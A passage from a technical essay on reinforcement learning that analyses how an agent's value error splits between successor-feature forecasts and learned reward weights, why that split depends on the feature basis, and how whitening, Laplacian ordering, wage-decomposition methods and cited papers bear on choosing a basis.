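The agent's prediction is at the top left and the truth is at the bottom right. Going down and then across gives a prediction error of +0.5 and a reward error of −1. Going across and then down gives a reward error of 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 and a prediction error of 4 − 3 = +1. Both pairs add up to −0.5.

The two orders differ because the effect of each error depends on whether the other has been corrected. The agent expects half a visit too many to B, which adds 0.5 to the value if B has its learned reward of 1 and adds 1 if B has its true reward of 2. The learned reward for B is 1 too low, which lowers the value by 1 over the true number of visits, 1, and by 1.5 over the forecast number, 1.5. The gap between the two orders is the interaction term from the previous section, which can now be interpreted without coordinates as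 the error in the agent's forecast of the value of r̂ − r, the difference between the learned and true reward functions. This function is 0 in A and −1 in B. The agent forecasts its value as −1.5, and its true value is −1, so the interaction is −0.5. If either the forecast or the reward is correct, the interaction is zero and the orders agree, as they do for state B and for the robot in both buildings.

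When both the forecast and the reward are wrong, the order in which they are corrected can decide which error looks larger. Suppose the agent expects 2 visits to B when the true number is 1, and predicts a reward of 3.5 there when the true reward is 2. Its value for A is 1 + 2 × 3.5 = 8, which is 5 more than the true value of 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. Correcting the forecast first lowers the value to 4.5, which attributes 3.5 of the error to the forecast and 1.5 to the reward. Correcting the reward first lowers it to 5, which attributes 3 to the reward and 2 to the forecast. Both calculations are correct, and neither involves a change of basis.

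Averaging over the orders gives +0.75 for prediction and −1.25 for reward in the original example. The average treats the two faults alike, but it is also a convention, and no single correction has an effect of +0.75. The four values in the table are more useful than any split for deciding what to fix. Either correction alone makes the agent's estimate for A worse. Correcting only the forecast changes the total error from −0.5 to −1, and correcting only the reward changes it to +1.

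### The same problem in wage statistics

Economists have known this ambiguity for half a century. Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, wanted to know how much of the wage gap between men and women comes from differences in qualifications and how much from differences in what employers pay for the same qualifications. The method, now called the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, fits a separate linear regression to each group. The average log wage of a group is then X̄·β, where X̄ lists its average characteristics, such as education and experience, and β lists the pay attached to each. With m for men and f for women, the gap is

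X̄ₘ·βₘ − X̄f·βf = (X̄ₘ − X̄f)·βₘ + X̄f·(βₘ − βf)
= (X̄ₘ − X̄f)·βf + X̄ₘ·(βₘ − βf).

The algebra is the same as before, with characteristics in place of successor features and pay coefficients in place of reward weights. In each line, the term with the difference in characteristics is the "explained" part of the gap, and the other term is the "unexplained" part, which researchers often read as a measure of discrimination. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) also gives a threefold version, with the product of the two differences as a separate interaction term.

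The 1973 paper called the choice between the two lines an index number problem, by analogy with choosing which year's quantities to use as weights in a price index. According to Cotton's *On the Decomposition of Wage Differentials* (1988), Oaxaca estimated both versions and treated them as the ends of a range that presumably contained the true components. Others chose a point in between. Jann lists Reimers's proposal to average the two groups' coefficients, which is the same as averaging the two orders, and Cotton's proposal to weight the coefficients by group size.

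For wages, the right order depends on a fact about how a labour market without discrimination would pay people. If it would pay everyone as men are paid now, the men's coefficients are the right ones for valuing the difference in qualifications. If it would pay everyone as women are paid now, the women's coefficients are the right ones. That fact may be hard to establish, but it means there is a correct value for the range to contain. An agent with two faults has no comparable missing fact, because an engineer can measure all four values in the table and still have no reason to prefer one order. Her plans can give her a reason. If she is going to collect new reward data this week and retrain the forecast next month, the order that starts with the reward gives the effect of each step.

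The wage literature also has an example of which parts of a split depend on the basis. *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions* (Oaxaca, 2009) analysed the salaries of American professors and found a gap of 26.6 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm, so very roughly per cent) between men and women. Differences in qualifications explained 17.6 points and 9.0 remained unexplained. The regression records each professor's highest degree relative to a reference category. The type of degree contributed −19.3 points to the unexplained part when this category was "no advanced degree", and −1.1 when it was "Ph.D." The constant term absorbed the difference, and the totals of 17.6 and 9.0 did not change.

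Switching the reference category is a change of basis for the regression's variables, including the constant. Its effect in the example of the professors' salaries should therefore carry over to successor features, where each feature's share of the prediction error depends on the basis even though the total does not. In the two-state world with one-hot features, the prediction error of +0.5 comes entirely from the second feature. If a programmer replaces the two features with their sum and their difference, the learned weights become (1, 0) and the error in the forecast becomes (0.5, −0.5). The entire +0.5 then comes from the first feature.

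### Testing a trained agent

Each order of correction corresponds to a test that an engineer can run on an agent with learned features.

The replacement test corrects the forecast by replacing ψ̂(s) with a measured average. The engineer starts the agent in state s many times, lets it follow its policy, and averages the discounted sum of the learned features φ̂ over the runs. Multiplying this average by ŵ estimates V[r̂](s). She can get the same number by averaging the discounted sum of the predicted rewards directly. Neither method needs the true rewards. If she records them as well, their average discounted sum estimates V(s), and she has both parts of the split from a single set of runs.

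The runs have to be long enough for discounting to make the remaining rewards negligible. In the two-state world, stopping after ten steps leaves out about 0.002 of V[r̂](A). With steady rewards and a discount factor of 0.95, it takes about 90 steps for the omitted part to fall to one per cent of the total.

The refitting test corrects the reward. The engineer freezes φ̂ and ψ̂, collects true rewards for a sample of states, and finds new weights by least squares, the method that agents with successor features already use for new tasks. The new weights times ψ̂(s) give V̂[r](s). She needs only states with their rewards, not long runs, but the sample must contain enough different states to determine all d weights. In the two-state world, the features (1, 0) and (0, c) with rewards of 1 and 2 give the weights (1, 2/c), so the value of A is 1 + 1.5c × 2/c = 4 for every c.

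Both tests avoid the difficulty with swapping parts between agents, because the new part is already in the agent's own basis. But the policy must stay fixed, because new weights might lead a greedy agent down a different path from the one ψ̂ predicts. In a forward-backward representation, this means keeping the old z as the policy's label while changing the z that multiplies F.

The regression must also give the same function in every basis. Ordinary least squares does, because it picks the function in the span that is closest to the observed rewards on the data. Ridge regression, a common variant, adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights, which depends on the basis. With one observation of each state and a penalty of 0.1 times the squared length, the fitted reward in B is 1.82 if c = 1 and 1.43 if c = ½. With ridge regression, the test would therefore show a difference between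 two agents that make the same predictions.

### An error bound for zero-shot agents

A published error analysis shows how functions and coordinates get mixed in practice. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods that prepare an agent in advance so that it can act on a new reward function immediately, without further training or planning. Their question differs from the one about V̂ − V. They bound the loss of the agent's policy, which is the gap between the best possible value and the value that the policy actually achieves. Three sources contribute to the bound:

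- inference error, when the agent cannot find the best policy for the new reward among those it has learned,
- reward error, when its features cannot express the new reward exactly,
- approximation error, when its learned representation differs from the true one.

The idea of separating the sources does not depend on a basis, but some of the formulas do. For agents that store successor features for several policies, the full theorem is

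loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · ‖φ‖ · minᵢ ‖wᵣ − wᵢ‖ + 2/(1 − γ) · ‖r − φ·wᵣ‖ + ‖wᵣ‖ · maxᵢ ‖ψᵢ − ψ̂ᵢ‖.

Here wᵣ are the weights fitted to the new reward, wᵢ are the weights of the stored tasks, and ψᵢ and ψ̂ᵢ are the true and learned successor features of the stored policies. The norm of a function is its largest value over all states and actions. For forward-backward representations, the bound instead contains the difference between the true successor measure m and the product F·B, and two terms that measure how far the learned F̂ and B̂ are from the reference F and B.

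| Term in the bounds | What it measures | Basis-free? |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, stored policies | ‖φ‖ times the distance between weight vectors | No |
| Reward | r − φ·wᵣ | Yes |
| Approximation, successor features | ‖wᵣ‖ times the distance between ψ and ψ̂ | No |
| Inference, forward-backward | m − F·B | Yes |
| Approximation, forward-backward product | F·B − F̂·B̂ | Yes |
| Approximation, forward factor | length of zᵣ times the distance between F and F̂ | No |

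The inference term for stored policies is the bound of Barreto and colleagues, so it has the weakness described in the previous section. The approximation term for successor features has a similar weakness. In the two-state world with scale c, the fitted weights are (1, 2/c) and the forecast for A is wrong by (0, 0.5c). The product of these two vectors' lengths is 1.12 when c = 1 and 5.10 when c = 10, although the error in the value is 1 in both cases.

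The term for the forward factor has another problem, because it needs a reference F that the theorem does not specify. Di Ventura and colleagues use the true factorisation, meaning the one whose product is closest to the successor measure, but many factorisations share this property. An agent that has learned F̂ = 2F and B̂ = ½B represents the successor measure as well as the reference does, yet the bound still includes a difference as large as F itself. The theorem also combines the learned F̂ with a zᵣ computed from the reference B, which makes sense only if both are in the same basis.

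Di Ventura and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their experiment. They used a simulated building of four rooms with 104 positions, small enough to compute every quantity exactly, and measured the approximation error for successor features as the largest value of (ψ − ψ̂)·wᵣ. They chose this measure because a grid has many equally short paths to a goal, and the policies that take them have the same values but different successor features, so the "true" ψ for a task is an arbitrary choice among them. Comparing values removes this ambiguity as well as the dependence on a basis, so there are two independent reasons to compare functions here. The weights wᵣ are fitted to the true reward, so the measure corresponds to the prediction error after the reward has been corrected, which is 1 in the two-state world, not 0.5.

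Di Ventura and colleagues found that the methods had total errors of similar size but from different sources. As the number of features increased, for instance, the reward error of the methods with successor features fell to zero, while the inference error of the agent with stored policies rose. They explain the rise by the larger space that a fixed set of policies has to cover. Part of the rise may come from the coordinates, however, because this inference error is a distance between weight vectors. Each feature marks a block of positions. Splitting one block into four turns a difference of 1 in one weight into a difference of 1 in each of four weights, which doubles the distance even though neither reward function has changed.

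### Reporting only what the data determine

*Reward Basis Decomposition* takes the basis-free approach as an explicit policy, for rewards without any dynamics. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, studied reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wanted to separate the preferences that all users share from those of individuals. A frozen network turns each prompt and response into a vector e of 4,096 numbers, and the reward for user u is

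rᵤ = eᵀV(w̄ + δᵤ).

The learned matrix V has K columns (8 in most of the analysis), so Vᵀe is a list of K learned features. All users share the weights w̄, and δᵤ is user u's deviation from them. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each user's recorded choices between two responses.

A change of basis here replaces V with VR and multiplies all weight vectors by R⁻¹, where R is an invertible K × K matrix. Eldagla and colleagues point out that this leaves even the penalties on large values unchanged, because they penalize the products Vw̄ and Vδᵤ rather than the weights themselves. They conclude that measurements on single columns of V are meaningless, since a suitable R can give a column any cosine (a measure of the angle between vectors) with the direction of a concept such as "confidence". They therefore report only the population direction Vw̄ and the user directions V(w̄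 + δᵤ).

The method's ability to find individual preferences was tested on 60 artificial users with planted likes and dislikes over 10 concepts. These users judged 1,200 responses in 14,400 pairs. For 37% of the distinct pairs, two users had opposite preferences, so no single direction could explain the data. On pairs held out from training, one direction for all users predicted preferences correctly 52% of the time, compared with 91% for each user's own direction. Over four random seeds, a user's own direction was on average 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. However, the method matched only about half of the artificial users to their own planted direction.

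The advantage of individual weights was approximately zero on two real datasets, PRISM (1,029 users) and Community Alignment (200 users with a median of 225 pairs each). On Community Alignment, the model predicted choices about 3 percentage points better than the pretrained reward model, but the whole gain came from the population direction. Setting every δᵤ to zero changed the accuracy by −0.0007, with a standard deviation of 0.0019. For new users, adapted weights did 1.2 points worse than the population direction with 5 pairs per user, and 0.5 points worse with 50.

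The null result on PRISM might be due to the small amount of data per user. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues planted a preference in PRISM's own vectors, giving two groups of users opposite tastes. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. A strong individual preference of this form would therefore have been visible, but they point out that PRISM could still contain weaker preferences, or ones that the vectors encode differently.

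Their results also suggest that basis-free reporting should go beyond directions and compare scores. They divided 941 users into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Yet their scores for held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and the two directions predicted the second half's choices almost equally well (67.0% and 67.2%). The population direction for PRISM and the pretrained reward model have a cosine of only 0.01, but their scores have a correlation of 0.63, so a cosine near zero doesn't mean here that the two reward models have little in common. A likely explanation is that the frozen network's vectors hardly vary in many of the 4,096 dimensions, so two directions can differ greatly there without much effect on any score. Vw̄ doesn't depend on the basis of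 the K features, but its cosines do depend on the coordinates of e.

The division between population and individual needs a convention of its own, and the matrix R has nothing to do with it. Add any vector a to w̄ and subtract it from every δᵤ. Each sum w̄ + δᵤ stays the same, and so does every user's reward, but Vw̄ changes. The choices in the data can't determine a, so the penalties have to. They are

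λ_pop ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ · (average over users of ‖Vδᵤ‖²),

where λ_pop and λ_δ set the strength of each. Suppose the user directions are given and have the average v̄. Setting the derivative with respect to Vw̄ to zero gives

Vw̄ = λ_δ / (λ_pop + λ_δ) · v̄.

Eldagla and colleagues analysed the population direction with λ_pop = 0.01 and λ_δ = 10, which makes Vw̄ 99.9% of the average user direction. With equal penalties, it would be half the average, and each user's "individual" part would contain the other half, which all users share. This factor changes only the length of Vw̄, while the accuracy of its predictions depends only on its direction. Using the average is also a choice, since one could instead weight users by how much data they provided, or take one user as the reference and describe how the others differ, as in a wage regression with a reference category. Oaxaca mentions that one can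 avoid the arbitrary reference category by making the coefficients of all categories sum to zero, which has nearly the same effect as these penalties.

Eldagla and colleagues also ran the model with λ_δ = 0 to check that the penalty was not suppressing individual differences, and setting δᵤ to zero again made no measurable difference. This result is harder to interpret because, with a penalty on the population term but none on the deviations, the objective is smallest when Vw̄ is zero and the deviations account for all of each user's direction. If the fitted population direction still predicted well, the division between the two terms probably reflected where training started and stopped. Comparing a user's own direction with another user's gives safer evidence, because it uses only the sums w̄ + δᵤ, which do not depend on the choice of a. The user's own direction had an advantage of 40 points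 for the planted preferences and approximately zero for the real ones.

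## The view that normalising the features fixes the basis

Comparing functions does not show which of the agent's features is wrong, or whether a wrong reward is due to a feature or to its weight. To answer those questions, an engineer needs a basis, which she can get by adopting a rule that every agent's features must satisfy. If only one basis satisfied the rule, she could compare two separately trained agents number by number and exchange their parts without estimating the map between them.

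Many systems already normalise their features, usually for practical reasons. The common rules leave very different amounts of freedom:

| Rule | Free numbers left | With 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| None | d² | 10,000 |
| Each feature has an average square of 1 | d² − d | 9,900 |
| Whitening | d(d − 1)/2 | 4,950 |
| Whitening, then ordering by distinct eigenvalues | 0, apart from signs | 0 |

### Scaling and whitening

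The mildest rule multiplies each feature by a constant so that its average square on the data is 1. Suppose states A and B of the two-state world each supply half of the data. The rule then removes the scale c that changed the engineer's verdict earlier, because an agent whose second feature is half as large has to double it. But features can still mix, because a feature that equals 1 in both states also has an average square of 1 and could replace either of the original two.

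*Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) instead scales the whole feature vector to length 1 in every state. In the two-state world this leaves two of the four numbers free, since each state's vector can still point in any direction. Each further state adds a condition, and with d(d + 1)/2 sufficiently different states, only rotations keep all the lengths at 1. However, some sets of features cannot be brought to this form by any linear map, so the rule changes the features themselves as well as their coordinates.

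Whitening is stricter than scaling each feature and always possible with independent features. Let Σ = E[φφᵀ] be the second-moment matrix of the features, which holds the average product of every pair of features on the data. The new features Σ^(−1/2)φ have the second-moment matrix

Σ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2) = I,

so they are uncorrelated, in the sense that their average products are zero, and each has an average square of 1. A further change of basis C preserves this only if CCᵀ = I. Both sides are symmetric, so this amounts to d(d + 1)/2 separate equations for d² numbers, and d(d − 1)/2 numbers stay free. The matrices that satisfy it are the rotations and their mirror images, such as the exchange of two features. For brevity, "rotation" will cover both.

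What whitening does achieve is to give lengths a meaning. For two reward functions with weights w₁ and w₂,

E[(r₁ − r₂)²] = E[(φ·(w₁ − w₂))²] = (w₁ − w₂)ᵀ Σ (w₁ − w₂),

and with Σ = I the right-hand side is the squared distance between the weight vectors. That distance is therefore the root-mean-square difference between the rewards on the data, which is a basis-free quantity. (Other data would give other distances.)

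Whitening the features fixes the memory rule that made two equivalent agents store different policies. Suppose tasks (1, 1) and (2.5, 2) are in memory and the new task is (1, 2). After whitening, the new task is 0.71 from the first and 1.06 from the second, whichever basis the agent started from, so every such agent overwrites the entry for (1, 1). Ridge regression also stops depending on the starting basis, because its penalty on the squared length of the weights becomes a penalty on the average squared reward.

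### The orthonormality loss in forward-backward training

The loss with which Touati and Ollivier normalise B pulls its second-moment matrix towards the identity, at no cost to the fit. Up to a constant factor, its gradient is that of

‖E[BBᵀ] − I‖² = E[(B(s)·B(s′))²] − 2 E[‖B(s)‖²] + d,

where s and s′ are independent draws from the data, and the norm on the left adds up the squares of all entries. The first term on the right penalises overlap between the features of different states, and the second rewards length, which stops B from shrinking to zero. The algorithm can estimate both from small batches, without storing an average matrix.

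The right-hand side depends on B only through inner products between states' feature vectors. A rotation leaves these unchanged, so whitened bases that differ by a rotation have the same loss. Normalising does remove the ambiguity over whether B or (E[BBᵀ])⁻¹B is the agent's feature vector, because the two are equal when E[BBᵀ] = I.

Normalising φ also fixes ψ only if ψ is trained to predict the discounted sum of future φ. Touati and colleagues found that their successor-feature agents did better with a loss that trains only the product ψ·z, which is all that the policy for z uses. Adding any vector orthogonal to z to ψ(s, a, z) leaves this loss unchanged. The loss therefore constrains ψ(s, a, z) along only one of d directions, and its components along the others depend on how the network generalises.

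### Rotations still move the error

In the two-state world the learned features are one-hot, and with equal data from both states they are white apart from a common factor, which cancels in every product. Exchange the two learned features. The agent's forecast for A becomes (1.5, 1) and its weights stay at (1, 1), so its predictions are the same as before. An engineer who still compares them with (1, 1) and (1, 2) gets

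- (0.5, 0)·(1, 2) = +0.5 from the forecast,
- (1, 1)·(0, −1) = −1 from the weights,
- (0.5, 0)·(0, −1) = 0 from the interaction.

Before the exchange, the forecast's part was +1, the weights' part was −1 and the interaction was −0.5. Other rotations have larger effects. If the learned basis is rotated by an angle θ, the forecast's part is 4 cos θ + 0.5 sin θ − 3 and the weights' part is 2 cos θ − 3. At 90 degrees, these parts are −2.5 and −3, and the interaction is +5.

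Whitening still limits how much the split can vary. Rescaling could make each part arbitrarily large, whereas over all rotations the forecast's part stays between about −7 and +1 and the weights' part between −5 and −1. No rotation can make the learned weights equal to the true ones, because rotations preserve length and (1, 1) is shorter than (1, 2), whereas a scale of ½ made them match exactly. But whitening gives this protection only against errors that change the average size of the reward. If the agent had predicted rewards of 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 2, exchanging the features would have hidden the mistake completely.

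### Ordering the features

White features have the same mean square in every direction, so their second moments cannot single out an axis. Most methods use a second matrix, taken from the dynamics, to pick out the axes. An eigenvector of a symmetric matrix L is a function g on the states for which Lg = λg, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are all different, the unit-length eigenvectors are unique up to sign and can be ordered by eigenvalue. If m eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors among themselves gives an equally good set, which leaves m(m − 1)/2 parameters free.

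The best-known example is the graph Laplacian, L = I − ½(P + Pᵀ), where P is the transition matrix under some policy. For a random walk on a map, an eigenfunction has a small eigenvalue if it changes little from one state to the next. In a long corridor, the eigenfunction with the smallest eigenvalue is constant, the next rises steadily from one end to the other, and later ones have more and more waves. Laplacian features are the first d eigenfunctions.

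The standard objective for learning the eigenvectors of L from experience is to minimise the sum of uᵢᵀLuᵢ over d orthonormal functions u₁, …, u_d. Suppose that two of the eigenvalues are 1 and 3, and rotate their eigenvectors by θ in the plane they span. The two terms become 1 + 2 sin²θ and 3 − 2 sin²θ, and their sum is 4 at every angle. Minimising the objective therefore gives the right span but no particular basis for it.

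Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing*, give the terms decreasing weights. With weights of 2 and 1, the sum in the example is 5 + 2 sin²θ, which is smallest when the rotation is zero or only flips the signs. They prove that, if the eigenvalues are distinct and the functions lie in the right span, the eigenvectors are the only minimum up to sign. With their default weights d, d − 1, …, 1, the weighted sum equals the plain objective for the first feature, plus that for the first two, and so on up to all d. The minimum must therefore make every initial part of the list as good as possible, which is enough to fix the list up to sign.

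They trained networks with ten outputs in grid and continuous mazes, and measured the average absolute cosine between each learned feature and the eigenvector in the same position. In one grid of rooms, the average was 0.239 with the plain objective and 0.991 with the weighted one. With the weighted objective, it was above 0.96 in five of the six settings and 0.779 in the sixth.

The choice of axes also affected behaviour when an agent used each feature as a separate reward for learning a skill. Skills from the weighted objective worked over a range of distances, but skills from the plain objective were all short. The plain objective should find the same span, so the two sets of features should work equally well for an agent that uses them only to predict value.

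Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023), in *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning*, showed that training may not reach the minimum even when it is unique. Training a neural network enforces orthonormality only through a penalty, and with a penalty of finite strength it can't converge exactly to the eigenvectors and may stop at a rotation of them. Earlier work tuned the penalty by comparing results with the true eigenvectors, which are unknown in a new environment.

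Their remedy makes the training asymmetric. They train the first feature independently of the others, the second to be orthogonal to the first, the third to be orthogonal to the first two, and so on. Extra variables enforce the conditions exactly and converge to multiples of the eigenvalues. They prove that if no eigenvalue repeats, the sorted eigenvectors are the only stable outcome, up to sign. The method came close to the true eigenvectors in 11 of 12 grid environments, each tested with 60 random seeds. The exception was GridRoomSym-4, whose name suggests a symmetric layout, where repeated eigenvalues would be expected. *Universal Sample-Based Embeddings of Higher-Order Objects* (2026) describes the method as recovering the true eigenvectors and eigenvalues with little tuning.

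Eigenvalues can tie even in a simple square room, where a function that rises from west to east has the same eigenvalue as one that rises from south to north. Two functions that rise along the diagonals are an equally valid pair of eigenvectors. Making the room slightly longer breaks the tie but hardly helps in practice, because sampling error can still rotate the estimated axes. If two eigenvalues differ by g and sampling error adds an off-diagonal entry ε between their eigenvectors, the axes turn by ½ arctan(2ε/g), which is 22.5 degrees when ε is half of g.

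### One policy at a time

Like other spectral choices, the Laplacian depends on the policy. In Remark 7, Touati and Ollivier consider the singular value decomposition of the successor measure. This decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of separate patterns sorted by strength. For a single policy, it fixes F and B together, up to signs and ties in strength. Whitening B and then rotating until the second-moment matrix of F is diagonal gives the same result.

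A forward-backward agent, however, has many policies that share a single B. Suppose that B is white and that the second-moment matrix of F is diagonal for one policy, with entries 3 and 1, but has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere for another. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees diagonalises the second matrix but makes the first non-diagonal. In general, no single rotation diagonalises the matrix for every policy. One could diagonalise the average of these matrices over the policies, but the basis would then depend on how much weight each policy gets.

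Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, avoid the difficulty by fixing one reference policy, such as a random walk. If a feature φᵢ is an eigenvector of that policy's transition matrix with eigenvalue λᵢ, its expected value k steps ahead is λᵢᵏφᵢ, so its successor feature is

ψᵢ = (1 + γλᵢ + γ²λᵢ² + …) φᵢ = φᵢ / (1 − γλᵢ).

The forecast ψ is just each feature multiplied by a constant, so no network has to learn ψ. With γ = 0.95, the constant is about 17 for a feature with eigenvalue 0.99 and 1 for a feature with eigenvalue 0.

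Côté-Gauthier and colleagues show that the saving comes from the span of the features, so the formula is a weaker argument for the eigenvector basis than it looks. If one step of the dynamics turns every feature into a combination of the same features, described by a matrix K, then (I − γK)⁻¹ turns φ into ψ. This works in any basis of such a span, and using eigenvectors only makes K diagonal.

They tested the idea in a grid with 84 free cells, where the goal moved between two places every 250,000 steps. Their spectral agents kept nearly the maximum return, while the method of Chua and colleagues and a deep Q-network lost most of theirs each time the goal moved. The test does not isolate the effect of the basis, since the spectral agents were given their current cell and the other two worked from images. The reference policy is a fixed random walk, and the agent acts greedily on its values.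 This is enough to reach a single goal, but the agent can get trapped when there are both rewards and penalties.

### When an exact factorisation exists

Touati and Ollivier proved that a finite environment has an exact forward-backward representation if the representation's dimension d is at least the number of state-action pairs. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that no smaller d is enough. The successor measure of a policy is an invertible matrix, so its rank equals the number of state-action pairs, and a product of two factors with d dimensions has rank at most d. A grid with 84 cells and four actions would need 336 dimensions, and a continuous environment would need infinitely many.

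In the smallest exact representation, B is an invertible square matrix, and a change of basis can turn it into any other invertible matrix of the same size. The basis is therefore arbitrary, and the span carries no information about the environment because it contains every reward function. With fewer dimensions, the span does carry information, since training has to select which reward functions to keep. But some errors are then unavoidable, because the agent treats any reward that is uncorrelated with every component of B as zero. Multiplying such a reward by 1,000 makes the error 1,000 times larger.

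Zheng and colleagues also propose a version that learns the successor measure of one fixed behaviour policy and then takes a single step of improvement. In small test problems it converged with errors about 100,000 times smaller than the original method's, and over ten benchmark domains its average performance was 24% higher. They designed it to stabilise training rather than to find a canonical basis, but using only one policy also removes Touati and Ollivier's obstacle, so the singular value decomposition can be used to choose a basis.

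### The best features fix a span

Performance might single out a basis where geometry leaves several candidates. In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) asked which d features give an agent the highest expected return on tasks it has not seen. He found that the same features are best for three kinds of random task: rewards drawn independently for each state and action, a single random goal, and a scattering of positive and negative rewards.

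The analysis assumes that a strong penalty keeps the agent close to a reference policy. To leading order, the expected gain for independent rewards or a random goal is then proportional to

Tr(φᵀ𝒜φ),

where the columns of φ are orthonormal features and 𝒜 is a fixed matrix. For a reward function r, the number rᵀ𝒜r measures how much the choice of action matters, as the average squared difference between an action's value and the mean value of the actions in the same state. The trace adds up this number over the features.

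Ollivier's result fixes the span of the features, assuming no tie between eigenvalues at the cut-off. He states the solution as the d leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from 𝒜 and the data distribution, which are one convenient basis for that span. Rotating φ leaves the trace unchanged, so every rotation of those eigenvectors gives the same expected return, and Ollivier himself says that the values and policies depend only on the span. The eigenvectors become unique up to sign only if the eigenvalues are distinct and the first k features are also required to be the best k for every k up to d. That requirement makes sense for an engineer who may later have to drop features to save memory.

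The best span also differs from the Laplacian one in general. In the simplest case, a deterministic environment with γ close to 1, Laplacian features come from adding the matrix I − γP to its time-reversed counterpart, while the best features come from adding the inverses of these two matrices. The results agree in special cases, such as when the random walk behaves the same forwards and backwards, which never happens if the state includes a speed. For γ close to 0, the best features vary quickly from state to state instead of slowly. Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the best features, and it is unclear how far the result extends beyond strongly penalised policies.

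Touati and colleagues compared ten ways of choosing features for successor features, and Laplacian features did well. This is evidence that those features span a useful space, but not evidence for their particular basis, because a rotated copy would have given the same policies if the agent had computed everything exactly.

### Whether training fixes a basis unaided

Even if no one imposes a rule, training might favour some bases. Many systems penalise the squares of their parameters. Take the reward table R = ΦW from before, with the penalty ‖Φ‖² + ‖W‖². For one feature, let a be the length of its column in Φ and b the length of its row of weights in W. Scaling by c changes their part of the penalty to

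c²a² + b²/c²,

which is smallest when the two terms are equal. The penalty therefore balances the scales of a feature and its weights. For all features together, consider a small change of basis, Φ(I + εX) and (I − εX)W. To first order, the penalty changes by 2ε times the trace of (ΦᵀΦ − WWᵀ)X. At a minimum this must vanish for every X, so

ΦᵀΦ = WWᵀ.

Balancing the features and weights imposes d(d + 1)/2 equations, as whitening does. It also leaves a rotation free, because rotating both factors together changes neither sum of squares. The balanced basis differs from the whitened one because features that account for more of the reward are larger in it.

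Balancing can happen without a penalty. If both factors follow the gradient of the same prediction error in very small steps, the difference between ΦᵀΦ and WWᵀ stays constant. Training that starts from small random values therefore stays nearly balanced. Rotating the starting values rotates the entire training path, so the final axes depend on the random start. The argument does not hold for agents like those of Chua and colleagues, who train the weights on the reward error and the features on the value error.

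Two common components of neural networks break the rotational symmetry. One is the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. If the first gradient is (3, 4), Adam's first step changes both parameters by the same amount, along (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated so that the same gradient is (5, 0), the step lies along the gradient, so the path of training depends on the choice of axes.

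Elementwise nonlinearities can also restrict the rotations. For example, if the network sets negative features to zero and the states have one-hot features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two features can only be swapped, because any other rotation would make an entry negative. If all features are well above zero in every state, small rotations remain possible.

Neither argument shows that separate training runs will produce the same basis, and the experiments of Wang and colleagues suggest that they need not. With the rotation-invariant objective, the features varied a lot between three runs, and their similarity to the eigenvectors was between 0.22 and 0.31 across the six settings. Ten eigenvectors rotated at random would score about 0.26 on average. Any bias from the networks and the optimiser therefore did not favour the eigenvectors or produce a common basis. But the experiments did not vary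 the optimiser or the nonlinearity, so they cannot rule out a stronger bias in other systems.

### A unique basis need not be a meaningful one

Suppose an engineer settles the rotation, the ties and the signs. She can now divide each error among the features, but the result depends on her rule. In the two-state world the total prediction error for A is +0.5 and the total reward error is −1, correcting the forecast first. Four bases, all but the first taken from the dynamics, divide them as follows:

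| Basis | Prediction error by feature | Reward error by feature |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0, +0.50 | 0, −1 |
| Singular vectors of the successor measure | +0.59, −0.09 | −1.17, +0.17 |
| Eigenvectors of the Laplacian | +0.60, −0.10 | −1.21, +0.21 |
| Eigenvectors of P | +0.50, 0 | −2, +1 |

The eigenvectors of P are a constant and an indicator of A. This basis is unique up to scale, but it is not white because the two eigenvectors are correlated. Only the one-hot basis confines the reward error to a single feature.

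It is easy to make the basis unique. For any d states with linearly independent features, there is exactly one basis in which those states have one-hot features, and choosing it fixes everything, including the signs. The weights are then the predicted rewards in those states, but another engineer could choose different states and get a different basis.

This example also suggests that a canonical coordinate is worth reporting only if someone cares about the particular function on states that it describes. The +0.60 in the Laplacian row means that the agent overestimates the discounted sum of one slowly varying function, by an amount worth 0.60 at the learned weight. This is true whatever basis the agent learned. For the delivery robot, "shelf" and "charger" are useful features because a building can change the reward for one without changing the reward for the other. Whitening and spectral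 ordering use only the data distribution and the dynamics, and these would be the same even if the two rewards always changed together.

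## The view that variation across tasks identifies the features

On the view that variation across tasks identifies the features, the right features are the ones whose rewards change separately from task to task, as the rewards for shelves and chargers can. An engineer could then find them by studying enough tasks.

Adding tasks does not by itself identify the features, because every change of basis fits all the tasks equally well. Each argument for this view therefore relies on an extra assumption about the true features or weights that most changes of basis would violate.

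### Disentangled cumulants

Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019) made an early case for this view in *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*. (A cumulant is any signal whose discounted sum an agent predicts.) They wanted features that natural changes affect one at a time, such as an object's horizontal position, height and colour. Formally, the best policy for controlling one feature must leave the expected values of the others unchanged. Most successor features then need no learning. While the agent moves an object sideways, the object's height feature stays at φ, so its discounted sum is φ + γφ + γ²φ + … = φ/(1 − γ).

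They divide each of k such quantities into m ranges and train one policy to reach each range. If the condition holds, these km policies can be combined to reach at least (m + 1)ᵏ goals. With six quantities and nine ranges each, 54 policies would reach at least a million goals.

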